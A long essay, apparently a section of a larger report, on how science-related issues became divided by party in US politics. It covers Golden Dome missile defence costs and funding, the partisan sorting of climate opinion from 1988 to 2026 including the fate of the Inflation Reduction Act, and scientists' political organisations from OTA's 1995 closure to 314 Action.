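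Space-based interceptors account for most of Golden Dome's estimated cost. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026), the budget office assumed 7,800 satellites that could engage ten missiles launched at almost the same time. Each satellite would need replacing after five years. Building and maintaining this layer for 20 years would cost about $720 billion, or $72 billion for each of the ten missiles. Nitze's second test, that adding defenses must cost less than adding the missiles to overcome them, is no easier to meet than it was in 1985.

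The American Physical Society revised its study of missile defence in February 2025, a few days after Trump's order. The panel asked whether the United States could stop one North Korean missile or a salvo of ten, and left out Russia and China, whose forces are much harder to intercept. It found that no American system had been shown to work against a realistic attack and that the main problems would probably remain unsolved for the next 15 years. The panel did not say whether the United States should stop trying, and it left others to judge what a partly effective defence would be worth.

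This argument was narrower than the one UCS had made in 1985, but the Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency still rejected the study's conclusion when it first appeared in 2022, according to Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022). Critics could also point to the panel's membership. Laura Grego, one of its two co-chairs, worked for UCS, and another member came from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the research organisation affiliated with the Council for a Livable World. However, other members worked at the Los Alamos and Livermore weapons laboratories, and the panel published the assumptions behind its calculations, so sceptical readers can check them without trusting anyone's motives.

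Opponents with very different politics have used the study's findings. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome*, a short scientific assessment, cites it. The libertarian Cato Institute's *Senate Decreases Golden Dome Funds in Recent Appropriations* draws on the study's leaders, Grego and Frederick Lamb, in calling for Congress to end the programme altogether. Cato objects to wasteful government spending and has no reason to help the Democrats.

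Politicians have responded to Golden Dome more predictably, largely along party lines. Senator Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat who had requested the budget office's estimate, called it "a massive giveaway to defense contractors", according to 10News' *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' now estimated to cost $1.2 trillion*. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Seek Answers on Golden Dome Funds* reported that Democrats had pressed for details of the spending while Republicans largely supported the cost. But in the 2026 defence bill, which provided about $13.4 billion for the programme, appropriators from both parties agreed that the Pentagon had told them too little to oversee it, and they demanded a full spending plan.

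Golden Dome's ties to one party have become a problem for it. Republicans gave it more than $24 billion in 2025 through reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority, so they needed no Democratic votes. The administration wanted $17.5 billion for 2027 and planned to get almost all of it the same way, but the reconciliation bill stalled in the Republican-controlled Senate, and Golden Dome's money was cut from it. Guetlein warned in August 2026 that without another source of funds "there is no Golden Dome", according to Colorado Politics' *General charged with Golden Dome raises alarm over future funding* (2026). Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative research institute, told the newspaper that the programme's association with an unpopular president could shorten its life and that it might need a new name after Trump leaves office.

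On 16 November the Republican-controlled Senate Appropriations Committee released a draft bill with $9.4 billion for Golden Dome. That was about $8.1 billion less than the administration wanted in total, but far more than the $400 million it had requested through ordinary appropriations (MeriTalk, *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*). Lawrence (2026), in *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*, reported the committee's view that relying on reconciliation "threatens" the programme's success. The cut therefore had more to do with how to pay for Golden Dome than with doubts about whether it would work.

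The draft was not yet law. The government was running on temporary funding that would expire on 11 December, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026). Aviation Week's *Golden Dome, Munitions Funding Protections Needed* (2026) reported that the White House was asking Congress to let it spend $5 billion more on Golden Dome in the meantime. An ordinary appropriations bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, so the Republicans who wanted steadier funding for the programme would need some Democratic votes.

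## Climate change: how an issue became sorted by party, 1988 to 2026

Politicians of both parties showed an early interest in global warming, and until the autumn of 1997 Republican and Democratic voters held similar views on it. By 2026 these voters were 62 percentage points apart on whether humans are causing it, and the parties were more completely divided than they had ever been over missile defence.

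### Republican interest in the late 1980s

Global warming became a national issue in the summer of 1988, during the worst American drought in fifty years. In June, James Hansen, a NASA climatologist, told a Senate committee he was 99% certain that the world was warming. He was one of a few outspoken scientists who made the public fully aware of the problem that summer, according to the American Institute of Physics' *The Public and Climate Change Since 1980*.

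Senator John Chafee, a Rhode Island Republican, had already held hearings on the greenhouse effect in 1986. George Bush, campaigning for president in August 1988, promised to fight it with "the White House effect". He was less enthusiastic in office. Members of his administration opposed a climate treaty in 1989, which set off a heated debate in the press about whether the world was warming (Krosnick, Holbrook and Visser, 2000, *The impact of the fall 1997 debate about global warming*).

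But in 1990 Bush signed amendments to the Clean Air Act that used cap and trade to reduce acid rain. Under cap and trade, the government limits total pollution and lets companies buy and sell permits to emit it. In 1992 he signed the United Nations climate convention, which set no binding limits on emissions, and the Senate approved it without a recorded vote.

### The Kyoto surveys

In the autumn of 1997 President Clinton and Vice-President Al Gore campaigned for a treaty with binding limits on emissions, which governments were to negotiate at Kyoto that December. Some Democrats had doubts, and in July the Senate had voted 95 to 0 against joining any treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy.

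The campaign opened on 6 October with a televised White House conference where scientists and other experts spoke. Krosnick and colleagues counted 12 television news stories on global warming in the three months before October and 224 in the next three. They finished interviewing a national sample of 688 adults the day before the conference, and asked 725 others the same questions between late December and mid-February.

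National opinion barely changed. Before the campaign, 77% thought the world had been warming, and afterwards 79% did. But the views of self-described strong Democrats and strong Republicans diverged.

| Percentage who agreed, before and after | Strong Democrats | Strong Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world has been warming | 73, then 87 | 68, then 69 | 5, then 18 |
| It will warm in future | 75, then 77 | 66, then 55 | 9, then 22 |
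| Government should limit air pollution by business | 88, then 94 | 84, then 80 | 4, then 14 |
| Countries receiving US aid should have to cut pollution | 74, then 84 | 67, then 70 | 7, then 14 |

Republicans became more doubtful about future warming, but Democrats accounted for nearly all the change on past warming, and both groups came to favor conditional aid more, so the changes were not all a Republican backlash. Strong partisans are a minority of any sample, so each percentage probably comes from about a hundred people, and chance could explain much of any one change. The evidence that all four gaps widened is stronger than the evidence for the size of any one of them.

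The researchers' earlier summary, Resources' *American Opinion on Global Warming*, shows that the party gap on past warming grew from 1 point to 20 among people who said they knew little or nothing about global warming. Among those who said they knew more, it grew only from 9 to 11. This is what one would expect if people without firm views were taking cues from their party, since they had the least other information to go on.

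Clinton's campaign also had some success. The share of Americans who called global warming extremely important to them personally rose from 9% to 11%, an increase of more than five million people, and that group had overwhelmingly shared his views before the campaign began. But the share willing to pay higher utility bills to reduce pollution fell from 77% to 72%. Clinton signed the Kyoto treaty but never sent it to the Senate.

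### McCain, Gore and the end of Republican support

John McCain, an Arizona Republican, and Joseph Lieberman, a Connecticut Democrat, tried to build a cross-party coalition around the method Bush had used against acid rain. Their bill would have capped emissions from large sources at their 2000 level. It failed 43 to 55 in October 2003, with six Republicans in favour and ten Democrats against. A second version, which included help for nuclear power, failed 38 to 60 in June 2005. The nuclear provisions drove away several Democrats and won over few if any new Republicans.

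Only about 12% of Senate Republicans voted for the 2003 bill, whereas 33% of the Republican senators who voted on Safeguard in 1969 had opposed it. Republican voters were much less united than their senators. In 2001, just over half believed that human pollution was causing global warming. The comparison is loose, because a senator can accept the science and still vote against a bill over its cost, but it suggests that politicians divided by party before voters did.

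Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* appeared in 2006. Around the time of its release, 75% of Republicans had an unfavourable view of him. In 2007 he featured in nearly a quarter of network news broadcasts about climate change and in more than half of the stories on Fox News, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *How Liberal Elites Have Cued Climate Polarization*. That year he also shared the Nobel Peace Prize with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The award publicly linked the scientists with a former Democratic presidential candidate, although they had not chosen to share a prize with him.

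Even then the parties had not fully divided over climate change. McCain and Barack Obama both promised cap and trade in their 2008 presidential campaigns. Newt Gingrich, a former Republican Speaker of the House, appeared with Nancy Pelosi, then the Democratic Speaker, in an advertisement for Gore's climate organisation.

Most of this cooperation ended within three years. In June 2009 the House passed a cap-and-trade bill by 219 to 212 with eight Republican votes, and the Senate never voted on it. A year later Bob Inglis, a South Carolina Republican who had proposed a carbon tax, lost his primary by more than two to one. His vote for the unpopular bank bailout of 2008 also hurt him. In late 2011 Gingrich, then seeking the Republican presidential nomination, called the sofa advertisement one of the dumbest things he had done in years.

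### The gap among voters

Since 1989, Gallup has asked Americans how much they worry about global warming. The 2000 and 2017 figures below come from the Breakthrough Institute's account of Gallup's polls. The averages come from Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*, which reports its March 2026 poll.

| Period | Democrats minus Republicans who worry "a great deal" |
|---|---|
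| 2000 | 14 points |
| 2009–2016, average | 34 points |
| 2017 | 49 points |
| 2017–2026, average | 58 points |

Between the two periods with averages, worry rose from 49% to 69% among Democrats and fell from 15% to 11% among Republicans. The gap widened by 24 points, 20 of which came from the rise among Democrats. The gap does not measure how much credibility scientists lost with Republicans, because it also grows when Democrats become more worried.

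Republicans' beliefs about the cause of warming changed more than Democrats' did, and this is a question scientists are well qualified to answer. In 2001, 72% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans attributed warming to human pollution. In 2026 the figures were 90% and 28%, so the gap had grown from 20 points to 62. Only 6% of Republicans worried a great deal about warming in 2026, the lowest share Gallup had recorded.

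Pew Research Center (2026) found that 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans thought the government was doing too little about climate change. The gap has been at least 51 points since Pew first asked in 2018. Few Republicans in Congress speak for the sizeable minority of Republicans who want the government to do more.

### Party cues in the news

In *Party Cues in the News*, the political scientists Merkley and Stecula (2020) asked whether Republican voters had become more sceptical about climate change because of what Democrats said. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a quarterly measure of this scepticism from 2001 to 2014 and a yearly one from 1986. They then used software to track party messages and other possible influences on opinion in news coverage over the same years, so that they could compare changes in scepticism with changes in what the public was hearing.

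Changes in scepticism were correlated with cues from both parties' leaders, but most strongly with cues from Democrats, including among Republican voters. To test whether the cues caused the change, the researchers ran an experiment with 3,000 Americans recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Republicans who saw Democratic politicians endorsing climate science reported more sceptical views.

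In an essay for the Breakthrough Institute, Merkley and Stecula explain why Democratic messages might matter so much. At times Democrats appeared in more than half of all news stories about climate change, and at least 90% of their messages supported the science or climate action. Republican leaders appeared less and less after 2001, eventually in fewer than one story in ten. Their messages were also inconsistent, with under 20% casting doubt on the science while George W. Bush was president and over 40% opposing the science or climate policy in Obama's second term. Republicans who followed the news would have found it easier to learn the Democrats' position than their own party's.

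The experiment strengthens the finding, but it measured what people said just after seeing a message, not what they believed years later. The polling evidence has a different weakness. Democrats talked most about climate change when major bills were pending, opponents of those bills were spending the most on lobbying, and the economy was in recession. Any of these could have made Republicans more doubtful.

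Other studies also found that voters were following politicians. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, compared climate change and evolution, two subjects on which many conservatives disagree with the scientific consensus. Conservatives who followed the news were more likely to doubt climate change, but following the news had no influence on their views of evolution. A general distrust of science therefore can't explain their climate scepticism.

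*A Cooling Climate for Change?* (Guber, 2013) found in Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010 that people sorted by party only as they acquired information and learned their leaders' positions. A voter can learn which side her party is on without learning anything about the climate, so this finding need not conflict with the Kyoto surveys, where the gap grew most among people who said they knew little.

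McConnell (2022), in *'The Green New Deal' as partisan cue*, tested the name of the Democrats' best-known climate proposal on 1,203 people in the rural West and found that the name itself acted as a partisan cue.

### Fossil-fuel money and the Marshall Institute

The best-known rival explanation blames companies and conservative institutes that spent decades disputing the science. *Climate Change Denial & Skepticism*, a review of the research, traces denial to conservative organisations and the energy industry. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway made a similar argument in their book *Merchants of Doubt*, with the Marshall Institute as a central example.

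Frederick Seitz and the other founders of the George C. Marshall Institute were eminent physicists, but not climate specialists. They had set up the institute to defend SDI. In 1989, as the Cold War was ending, they published a report suggesting that changes in the sun might explain much of the warming so far, and they briefed Bush's White House on it. ExxonMobil later helped fund the institute, which closed in 2015. Some of its staff and its climate work moved to a new counter-expert group, the CO2 Coalition.

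The dates support this explanation in one respect. The report came out eight years before Clinton's Kyoto campaign and 17 years before Gore's film, so it cannot have been a reaction to either.

Merkley and Stecula reply that few voters heard the deniers. In news coverage from 1984 to 2014, including the *Wall Street Journal* and Fox News, people who denied climate change appeared in at most 25% of articles. Industry groups appeared more often over time but denied the science in only 16% of their messages, mostly around the time of Kyoto. Only 8% of the articles the researchers coded by hand gave doubts about the science the same weight as the consensus or rejected the science outright.

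Even a quarter of articles could be enough to leave an impression. For at least ten years, most Americans wrongly believed that scientists substantially disagreed about whether global warming existed. *Getting Warmer*, by Krosnick, Malka and Yeager, suggests journalists' attention to sceptics as one possible reason. The Breakthrough Institute's *Debate*, which introduces that essay and a reply by the climate campaigner George Marshall, includes the objection that a confident performer with a good story will persuade more people than "a nervous scientist who cannot speak without caveats". Counting appearances would not measure this difference in persuasiveness.

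A bigger problem for Merkley and Stecula is that the institutes could influence politicians directly, without reaching voters. The two accept that the institutes' campaign may have had an important effect on Republican officeholders. If Republican leaders kept quiet because industry and conservative groups had persuaded or frightened them, voters heard mainly from Democrats. Voters would still have reacted to Democratic messages, but the institutes would have helped cause that reaction.

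The two explanations are therefore compatible. Organised opposition probably did more to turn Republican politicians against climate action, and party cues probably did more to spread the division to voters. Nobody has measured how much each contributed.

### How much the scientists contributed

Little evidence shows that climate scientists' advocacy caused the partisan sorting. Merkley and Stecula measured messages from parties, and no study has followed scientists' campaigning over the same period and separated its effect from politicians' effect.

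The limited evidence mostly suggests that scientists were not the main cause of the widening gap between the parties. In Merkley and Stecula's research, an overwhelming majority of the coverage cited experts or scientists, while the share mentioning politicians doubled, from about a quarter around the time of Kyoto to over half in 2014. The growing presence of politicians fits the widening gap much better than the presence of scientists does. In 1988, when scientists such as Hansen were the main people raising the alarm, a Republican candidate thought it worthwhile to promise action.

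Hansen became more openly political. In 2004 he said he would vote for John Kerry, the Democratic candidate for president, and police later arrested him at protests against coal mining and an oil pipeline. Some Republicans may have trusted him less as a result. But he did not always side with the Democrats. In 2009 he opposed their cap-and-trade bill because he preferred a tax whose proceeds would go back to the public.

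Scientists could perhaps have done more to find Republican allies, but this also depended on Republicans being willing to be seen working with them. Katharine Hayhoe, a climate scientist and evangelical Christian, wrote a chapter for an environmental book that Gingrich was editing. He dropped the chapter during his presidential campaign after conservative commentators attacked it.

### The Inflation Reduction Act

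In August 2022 the Democrats passed the Inflation Reduction Act, the largest climate law in American history, without any Republican votes. The Senate passed it 51 to 50, with Vice-President Kamala Harris breaking the tie, and the House passed it 220 to 207. Official estimates put the cost of its energy and climate measures at about $370 billion over ten years.

Democrats passed the Act through reconciliation, which is limited to taxes and spending. This helps explain why the Act relied on tax credits for clean power, factories and electric cars and did not cap emissions. Democrats also hoped the credits would create jobs in Republican districts and so give Republicans a reason to protect them.

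Most of the announced factory investment went to Republican districts. In August 2024, 18 House Republicans urged Speaker Mike Johnson not to repeal all the energy credits. In March 2025, 21 signed a similar letter, and four Republican senators wrote one the next month.

In July 2025 Republicans used reconciliation to pass President Trump's One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which repealed much of the law. No Democrat voted for the act. Only two House Republicans voted against the final version, so nearly all those who had defended the credits voted for a bill that ended some of them.

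| Provision of the 2022 Act | What the 2025 law did |
|---|---|
| Credits for buying electric cars | Ended after September 2025 |
| Credits for home efficiency and rooftop solar panels | Ended after December 2025 |
| Credits for wind and solar power | Only for projects begun by 4 July 2026 or in service by the end of 2027 |
| Credits for geothermal power, new nuclear plants and battery storage | Kept in full for projects begun by the end of 2033, with limits on Chinese involvement |
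| Credit for existing nuclear plants | Kept to 2032 |
| Credit for capturing carbon dioxide | Kept, and raised for carbon dioxide used to extract oil |
| Credit for low-carbon fuels | Extended from 2027 to 2029 |
| Credit for making batteries and other clean-energy parts | Mostly kept, but ended for wind parts after 2027 |
| Fee on methane from oil and gas | Postponed to 2034 |

Benefits to Republican constituents explain part of this pattern. Battery factories employ many people in a few places, such as Georgia, and the manufacturing credit survived while the credit for electric-car buyers did not. Farm-state Republicans wanted the fuel credit, and oil companies had an interest in carbon capture.

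But wind power also had supporters in Republican states. Iowa gets more than half its electricity from wind, and Texas produces more wind power than any other state. Senators Chuck Grassley of Iowa and Lisa Murkowski of Alaska could not prevent the cuts, but they helped remove a proposed new tax on wind and solar projects, and Murkowski helped secure an extra year for developers to begin building.

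The technologies that kept their tax credits also had earlier Republican support or few ties to the Democrats. Republicans had backed nuclear power for decades, and Congress had enlarged the carbon-capture credit in 2018 with votes from both parties. Trump had attacked wind turbines and electric cars for years. Cost was another reason to cut the credits for wind, solar and electric cars. They were among the most expensive, and Republicans needed savings to pay for tax cuts.

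The Act lost much of its content within three years, as one would expect from the research on party-line laws. Merkley and Stecula had warned after the 2020 election that beating Republicans at the polls was unlikely to produce lasting climate policy. But in 2022 there was no sign that ten Republican senators, enough to overcome a filibuster, would support anything on the same scale. The realistic alternative for climate campaigners was a much smaller law. The Act paid for three years of new construction, and several of its credits are due to run into the 2030s.

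Congress had passed a smaller law of this kind the year before. The infrastructure act of November 2021 won 19 Republican votes in the Senate and included billions of dollars for electric-car chargers, power lines and hydrogen projects. The 2025 tax law did not repeal it, but the Trump administration suspended the charger programme in February 2025 and cancelled awards for hydrogen projects in California and the Pacific Northwest that October. These were among many actions outside the tax law. Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) reported that Trump's second term had brought quick reversals of Biden-era and older policies on clean technology and emissions. Republican votes had helped to protect the infrastructure act from repeal, but they did not stop a president who opposed it from withholding the money.

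## Scientists' campaign organisations, 1995 to 2026

Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) on 29 September 1995. The laboratory scientists had cited OTA's doubts about SDI in their 1986 open letter. OTA was a government agency that did not campaign, and for most of its life it had worked hard to stay out of party politics. In 2006, its best-known director and another former staff member helped to lead a group that tried to influence elections.

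### The closure of the Office of Technology Assessment

Six senators and six representatives, half from each party, governed OTA, as Keiper (2005) recounts in *Science and Congress*. A committee chairman who wanted a study needed the agreement of the committee's senior member from the other party. OTA's reports set out options without choosing between them. The office cost about $20 million a year, or 1% of what Congress spent on itself.

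The Republicans who won both chambers in November 1994 had promised to cut that spending. Senate leaders wanted to save $200 million in the first year, according to *Pessimistic Outlook for Office of Technology Assessment* (1995), a bulletin from the American Institute of Physics. Closing OTA would save only about a ninth of that, but abolishing an agency would show that Republicans were serious. They also argued that OTA duplicated work elsewhere and was too slow, since a typical report took 18 to 24 months.

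Some Republicans had long thought OTA leaned towards the Democrats. In 1977 its first director resigned amid reports that Senator Edward Kennedy, who chaired its board, had pushed him out to make room for an aide. Both men denied this, but a Republican quit the board, complaining that Kennedy had made OTA a "one-man operation". The next director stopped board members from placing their own people on the staff, and OTA's reputation recovered.

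OTA then published three reports on SDI. The first, a 1984 background paper by a single contractor, put the chance of a working defence so low that it "should not serve as the basis of public expectation or national policy". OTA's usual outside panels had not reviewed it. The fuller reports of 1985 and 1988 were also pessimistic, and Democrats used the last one to argue for a smaller programme. When OTA closed, some people in Washington called the closure "Reagan's Revenge", according to io9's *A Key Reason Why U.S. Politicians Don't Understand Science*.

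Revenge explains little of the vote. Keiper writes that the large class of new members was practically unaware of OTA, so few of them can have held a grudge over its reports from the 1980s. In June 1995 the House, despite its Republican majority, narrowly voted to keep a smaller OTA inside the Library of Congress, as Sternberg reported in *OTA, Fighting For Its Life In Congress, Draws From Both Sides*. Amo Houghton, a New York Republican, led the effort to save OTA, and Democratic senator Harry Reid was among the agency's critics. But in July negotiators from the two chambers agreed to end its funding.

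The evidence for a more general distrust is better. A handful of conservatives had tried to end OTA's funding in 1993, before their party controlled Congress. In 2001, Newt Gingrich, who had been Speaker in 1995, explained the closure by saying, "We constantly found scientists who thought what they were saying was not correct."

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Fact Sheet Office of Technology Assessment* calls symbolism by far the main reason for OTA's closure. Symbolism probably does explain why Republicans wanted to close an agency, but distrust may have helped them choose this one. OTA was also an easy target because it worked mainly for committee chairmen, which left most members with no reason to defend it.

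Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019) argues that neutrality contributed to OTA's closure. The office had few enemies but no constituency, and if it had been less neutral, one party's support might have saved it. But the Democrats were the party most likely to have supported OTA, and they lost both chambers of Congress in the 1994 election. Their support would have protected the office until then and probably made it a more tempting target in 1995.

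Congress later rebuilt part of the capacity it lost with the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). *The Office of Technology Assessment* (Sargent, 2020) reports that the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditing agency, produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019 and then opened a larger science office. Attempts to revive OTA have failed. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and physicist, led one of them, and Physics Today's *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die* reports that the parties still disagreed about reviving the office at a hearing in December 2019. Zach Graves, who favoured a revival, worried that its mostly Democratic supporters could politicise a new office before it opened.

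### The statement of February 2004

On 18 February 2004 the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) released a statement accusing George W. Bush's administration of distorting science for political ends. The statement said officials had censored government scientists, put unqualified people on advisory committees and disbanded committees whose advice they did not want. It said past administrations had sometimes done such things, but less systematically. More than 60 prominent scientists signed at first, including 20 Nobel laureates. Another 15,000 scientists signed over the next four years, according to the UCS's *2004 Scientist Statement on Restoring Scientific Integrity to Federal Policy Making* (2008).

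The text was worded to avoid sounding Democratic. It opened with a quotation from Bush's father on the impartiality of science and credited Richard Nixon with the Clean Air Act of 1970. But some of the signers had a history of opposing Republican presidents' programmes. Garwin and Panofsky had testified against Nixon's projects. The Johnson campaign's scientists had invited another signer, Arthur Kornberg, to the White House in 1964.

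John Marburger, Bush's science adviser, was a physicist and a Democrat. In April he sent Congress a 20-page reply calling the report that accompanied the statement "wrong and misleading". The published summary, *Administration Summary Response* (2004), answers the charges one by one. UCS had said the White House censored the climate section of an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) report in 2003. The administration answered that the agency had dropped a four-page draft because a 205-page plan for climate research was due a month later. Physics Today's *Marburger Refutes Claims That Bush Administration Misuses Science* (2004) reported that Kurt Gottfried, the Cornell physicist who chaired UCS's board, called this explanation "not plausible" and pointed to a leaked EPA memorandum about the White House's edits.

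UCS had the better evidence on that charge, because the memorandum was written during the dispute and a research plan is a poor substitute for a public summary of what scientists know. Other charges depended on motive, which was harder to prove. UCS said that officials had dismissed two advisory panels, one on nuclear weapons and one on arms control. The administration answered that both panels' charters had expired, that it had since reauthorised the arms-control panel, and that other bodies could advise on nuclear weapons. This answer did not settle whether officials had let the panels lapse to avoid unwelcome advice. The administration did admit that a proposed EPA rule had copied passages from outside memoranda without citing them, and called this "unfortunate".

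The statement asked for laws and rules against censoring government research. In March 2009 President Obama told federal agencies to write policies on scientific integrity, though Congress never put them into law. Several signers joined his administration, including John Holdren as science adviser and Jane Lubchenco as head of the government's ocean and weather agency. Both were leading scientists whom a Democratic president might have chosen even if they had not signed. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to return to the scientific integrity policies in force before Joe Biden took office until they had written new ones.

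### Campaigning for Kerry

In June 2004, 48 Nobel laureates signed a letter criticising Bush's science policies and endorsing John Kerry. Nick Smith, a Michigan Republican who chaired the House subcommittee on research, called the signers "passionate liberal ideologues" and singled out the physicist Burton Richter. Richter replied that his last dinner at the White House had been at Reagan's invitation and that he had published an article supporting Bush's withdrawal from the Kyoto climate treaty. Vice-President Dick Cheney's office pointed out that 16 of the laureates had given money to Democrats, and Richter observed that the other 32 had not, according to Physics Today's *Push for Kerry by Scientists Draws Republican Ire* (2004).

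Richter also said that the laureates and UCS were not working together, but Smith treated them as one group. When UCS published a second report in July, Smith said that its funders included the Barbra Streisand Foundation and that the scientists who had endorsed its charges were "nothing more than liberal activists". Marburger kept disputing the facts, much as he had in April. Republicans had already accused UCS of partisanship during the SDI debate, so Smith might have done so without the Kerry letter. But the letter made the accusation easier, and UCS suffered part of the damage from an endorsement it had not made.

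The activists answered that Bush had left them no neutral position. Henry Kelly, president of the Federation of American Scientists, cited the decline of scientific advice, along with research budgets, visas for foreign researchers and stem cells, and said that "even the person most determined to stay out of politics is drawn in". Peter Agre, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, told Minnesota Public Radio (2004) that when so many laureates took the same side, people should not assume they were irrational hotheads. Their agreement shows that their concern was serious, but academics already leaned Democratic, so a lopsided list would not have surprised a Republican. Harold Varmus, a former director of the National Institutes of Health, weakened the argument further by saying that he also opposed Bush over the Iraq war and social and economic policy, although some of his colleagues wanted to talk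 only about science.

Two groups took the endorsement to voters. Scientists and Engineers for Kerry planned to recruit scientists to speak and campaign for him, according to a *News & Views item* (2004). Scientists and Engineers for Change had no formal tie to his campaign and was a 527 group, a political organisation that could raise unlimited money to influence elections. It announced itself on 27 September with a budget of $100,000, mostly for travel, and sent at least 25 speakers to ten contested states, the Taipei Times (2004) reported. One of its founders was Vinton Cerf, an architect of the internet and a registered Republican, but the White House science office said that the group's message had "everything to do with politics" (Fox News' *Scientists Stump for Kerry* (2015)).

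Adjusted for inflation, the Johnson campaign's scientists had spent about thirty times as much. Kerry won five of the ten states, and Al Gore had won all five in 2000. Kerry lost the election, and Richter thought the scientists had organised too late to have much influence.

### Scientists and Engineers for America

Several of the same people founded Scientists and Engineers for America (SEA) in September 2006, six weeks before the congressional elections, to turn the 2004 effort into a permanent organisation. SEA claimed nearly 5,000 members within weeks. Its 19 advisers included eight Nobel laureates and both of President Clinton's science advisers. One of the latter, John Gibbons, had directed OTA when it was most careful to stay neutral. Kelly, one of SEA's founders, had also worked at OTA.

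SEA was also a 527 group, but it did not endorse candidates. It published their records on stem cells, global warming and the teaching of evolution, and challenged their statements. Mike Brown, its director, criticised George Allen, a Republican senator from Virginia, for signing a letter that said little evidence linked warming to human activity. Allen lost narrowly, though a video in which he used a racial slur probably hurt him more than SEA's criticism did. Kelly wanted SEA to criticise either party for distorting science. But Neal Lane, Clinton's other science adviser, told Physics Today (*Scientists go political in new organization*, 2006) that most of the people involved were "probably Democrats" and that he expected opponents to call the group liberal.

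Most scientific societies are nonpartisan, and they were reluctant to work with SEA. By April 2007 it had become an educational charity, and Brown said, "We realized we didn't want to politicize science" (*Campaign aims at scientists and engineers*, Physics Today, 2007). It would now help scientists of any party run for office, beginning with school boards. Vernon Ehlers, a Republican congressman with a doctorate in nuclear physics, had disliked SEA's election work, but he offered to help write a guide for candidates if it really was nonpartisan. The critics' case is stronger here than in 2004, because SEA's own director had come to agree with part of it.

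SEA later had about 7,100 members. Its website is now inactive, and there seems to be no public account of when or why it closed. Its founding grievances may have ended when Bush left office in January 2009, since almost every demand in its "bill of rights" for scientists concerned something his officials had done. Kelly left the Federation of American Scientists that year for a post in Obama's Energy Department. Protest groups can weaken under a friendly president, as the antiwar movement did, but nobody has shown that this happened to SEA.

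### Science Debate

The journalist Chris Mooney, in *Scientists of America, Unite!*, had hoped that SEA would finally try to unseat politicians who misused science. In late 2007 he helped start Science Debate, which had a milder aim. It asked the presidential candidates to hold a televised debate on science and promised to favour none of them. The American Association for the Advancement of Science and the National Academies, the kind of bodies that had been wary of SEA, became co-sponsors. Ehlers and Rush Holt, a physicist and Democratic member of the House, supported it.

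No candidate ever agreed to the debate. Barack Obama and John McCain instead answered 14 questions in writing in 2008, and the major-party nominees of 2012 and 2016 also answered written questions. In his 2016 answer on climate change, Donald Trump put the term in quotation marks. The answers gave voters a record of what each candidate had promised, but Science Debate could not hold the winner to those promises. The group was a small charity that relied heavily on volunteers, and it later became a project of the National Science Policy Network, an association of early-career scientists.

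Science Debate got cooperation from Republicans that the 2004 groups could not, mainly because it asked little of them. Candidates could fill in its questionnaire without changing any of their policies.

### 314 Action

Shaughnessy Naughton, a chemist who had lost two Democratic primaries for Congress in Pennsylvania, founded 314 Action in 2016 and named it after the first digits of pi. It recruits, trains and funds scientists, engineers and doctors to run for office as Democrats. Ehlers, a Republican who had supported bills to bring back OTA, would not have qualified for its help. The main organisation is a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors, although it has said that most of their gifts are small. Its political action committee, the 314 Action Fund, spends money on elections. By November 2020 the fund had never endorsed a Republican, according to Scientific American's *New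 Scientist-Candidates for U.S. Congress Fared Worse Than Expected in 2020* (2020).

In 2018, 314 Action spent more than $2 million. The Scientist (2018) reported that nearly 50 candidates with scientific or technical backgrounds sought House seats that year, all of them Democrats, and that 30 lost in the primaries. Seven newcomers endorsed by 314 Action won House seats. One of them, the New Jersey dentist Jeff Van Drew, joined the Republicans a year later, and two others lost their seats in 2020 and 2022. The other four were still in the House at the start of 2026.

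The group calls 2024 its most successful year, although the Democrats lost the presidency and the Senate. 314 Action (2025) says that it helped to elect or re-elect 248 Democratic scientists, 225 of them in state and local races, and to take three House seats from Republicans. It also advertises that 94% of the federal incumbents it endorsed won, but House incumbents of both parties normally win more than 90% of their races, so that figure is weak evidence that the group made a difference. The three gains are stronger evidence, but the Democratic Party and many other donors also spent on those races.

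The group spent more, and earlier, on the 2026 elections. By May it had put nearly $7.9 million into Democratic primaries, compared with just over $3 million in the whole 2024 primary season, and had endorsed more than 300 candidates (314 Action Fund, 2026). Its total reached $12 million by July, its most in any election cycle, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats with science backgrounds see $12 million boost from STEM PAC* (2026). Its goal was $50 million. There is no reliable count yet of its candidates' November results.

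Like the Council for a Livable World, 314 Action has most influence in primaries, where it can choose between Democrats. It is less clear what science gains when a chemist wins a seat that a Democratic lawyer would otherwise have held, because the two would almost certainly vote the same way on issues that divide the parties, such as the 2025 repeal of the clean-energy credits. A scientist is more likely to make a difference through work that few other members would take up, such as Foster's attempt to revive OTA.

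### Party ties and survival

| Organisation | Legal form | Rule on parties | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union of Concerned Scientists | Charity | Cannot endorse candidates | Active since 1969 |
| Scientists and Engineers for Change | 527 group | Opposed Bush, with no formal tie to Kerry | Ended after the 2004 election |
| Scientists and Engineers for America | 527 group, then charity | No endorsements | Inactive |
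| Science Debate | Charity | Put the same questions to all candidates | Part of another organisation |
| 314 Action | Nonprofit with a political action committee | Supports Democrats | Active since 2016 |

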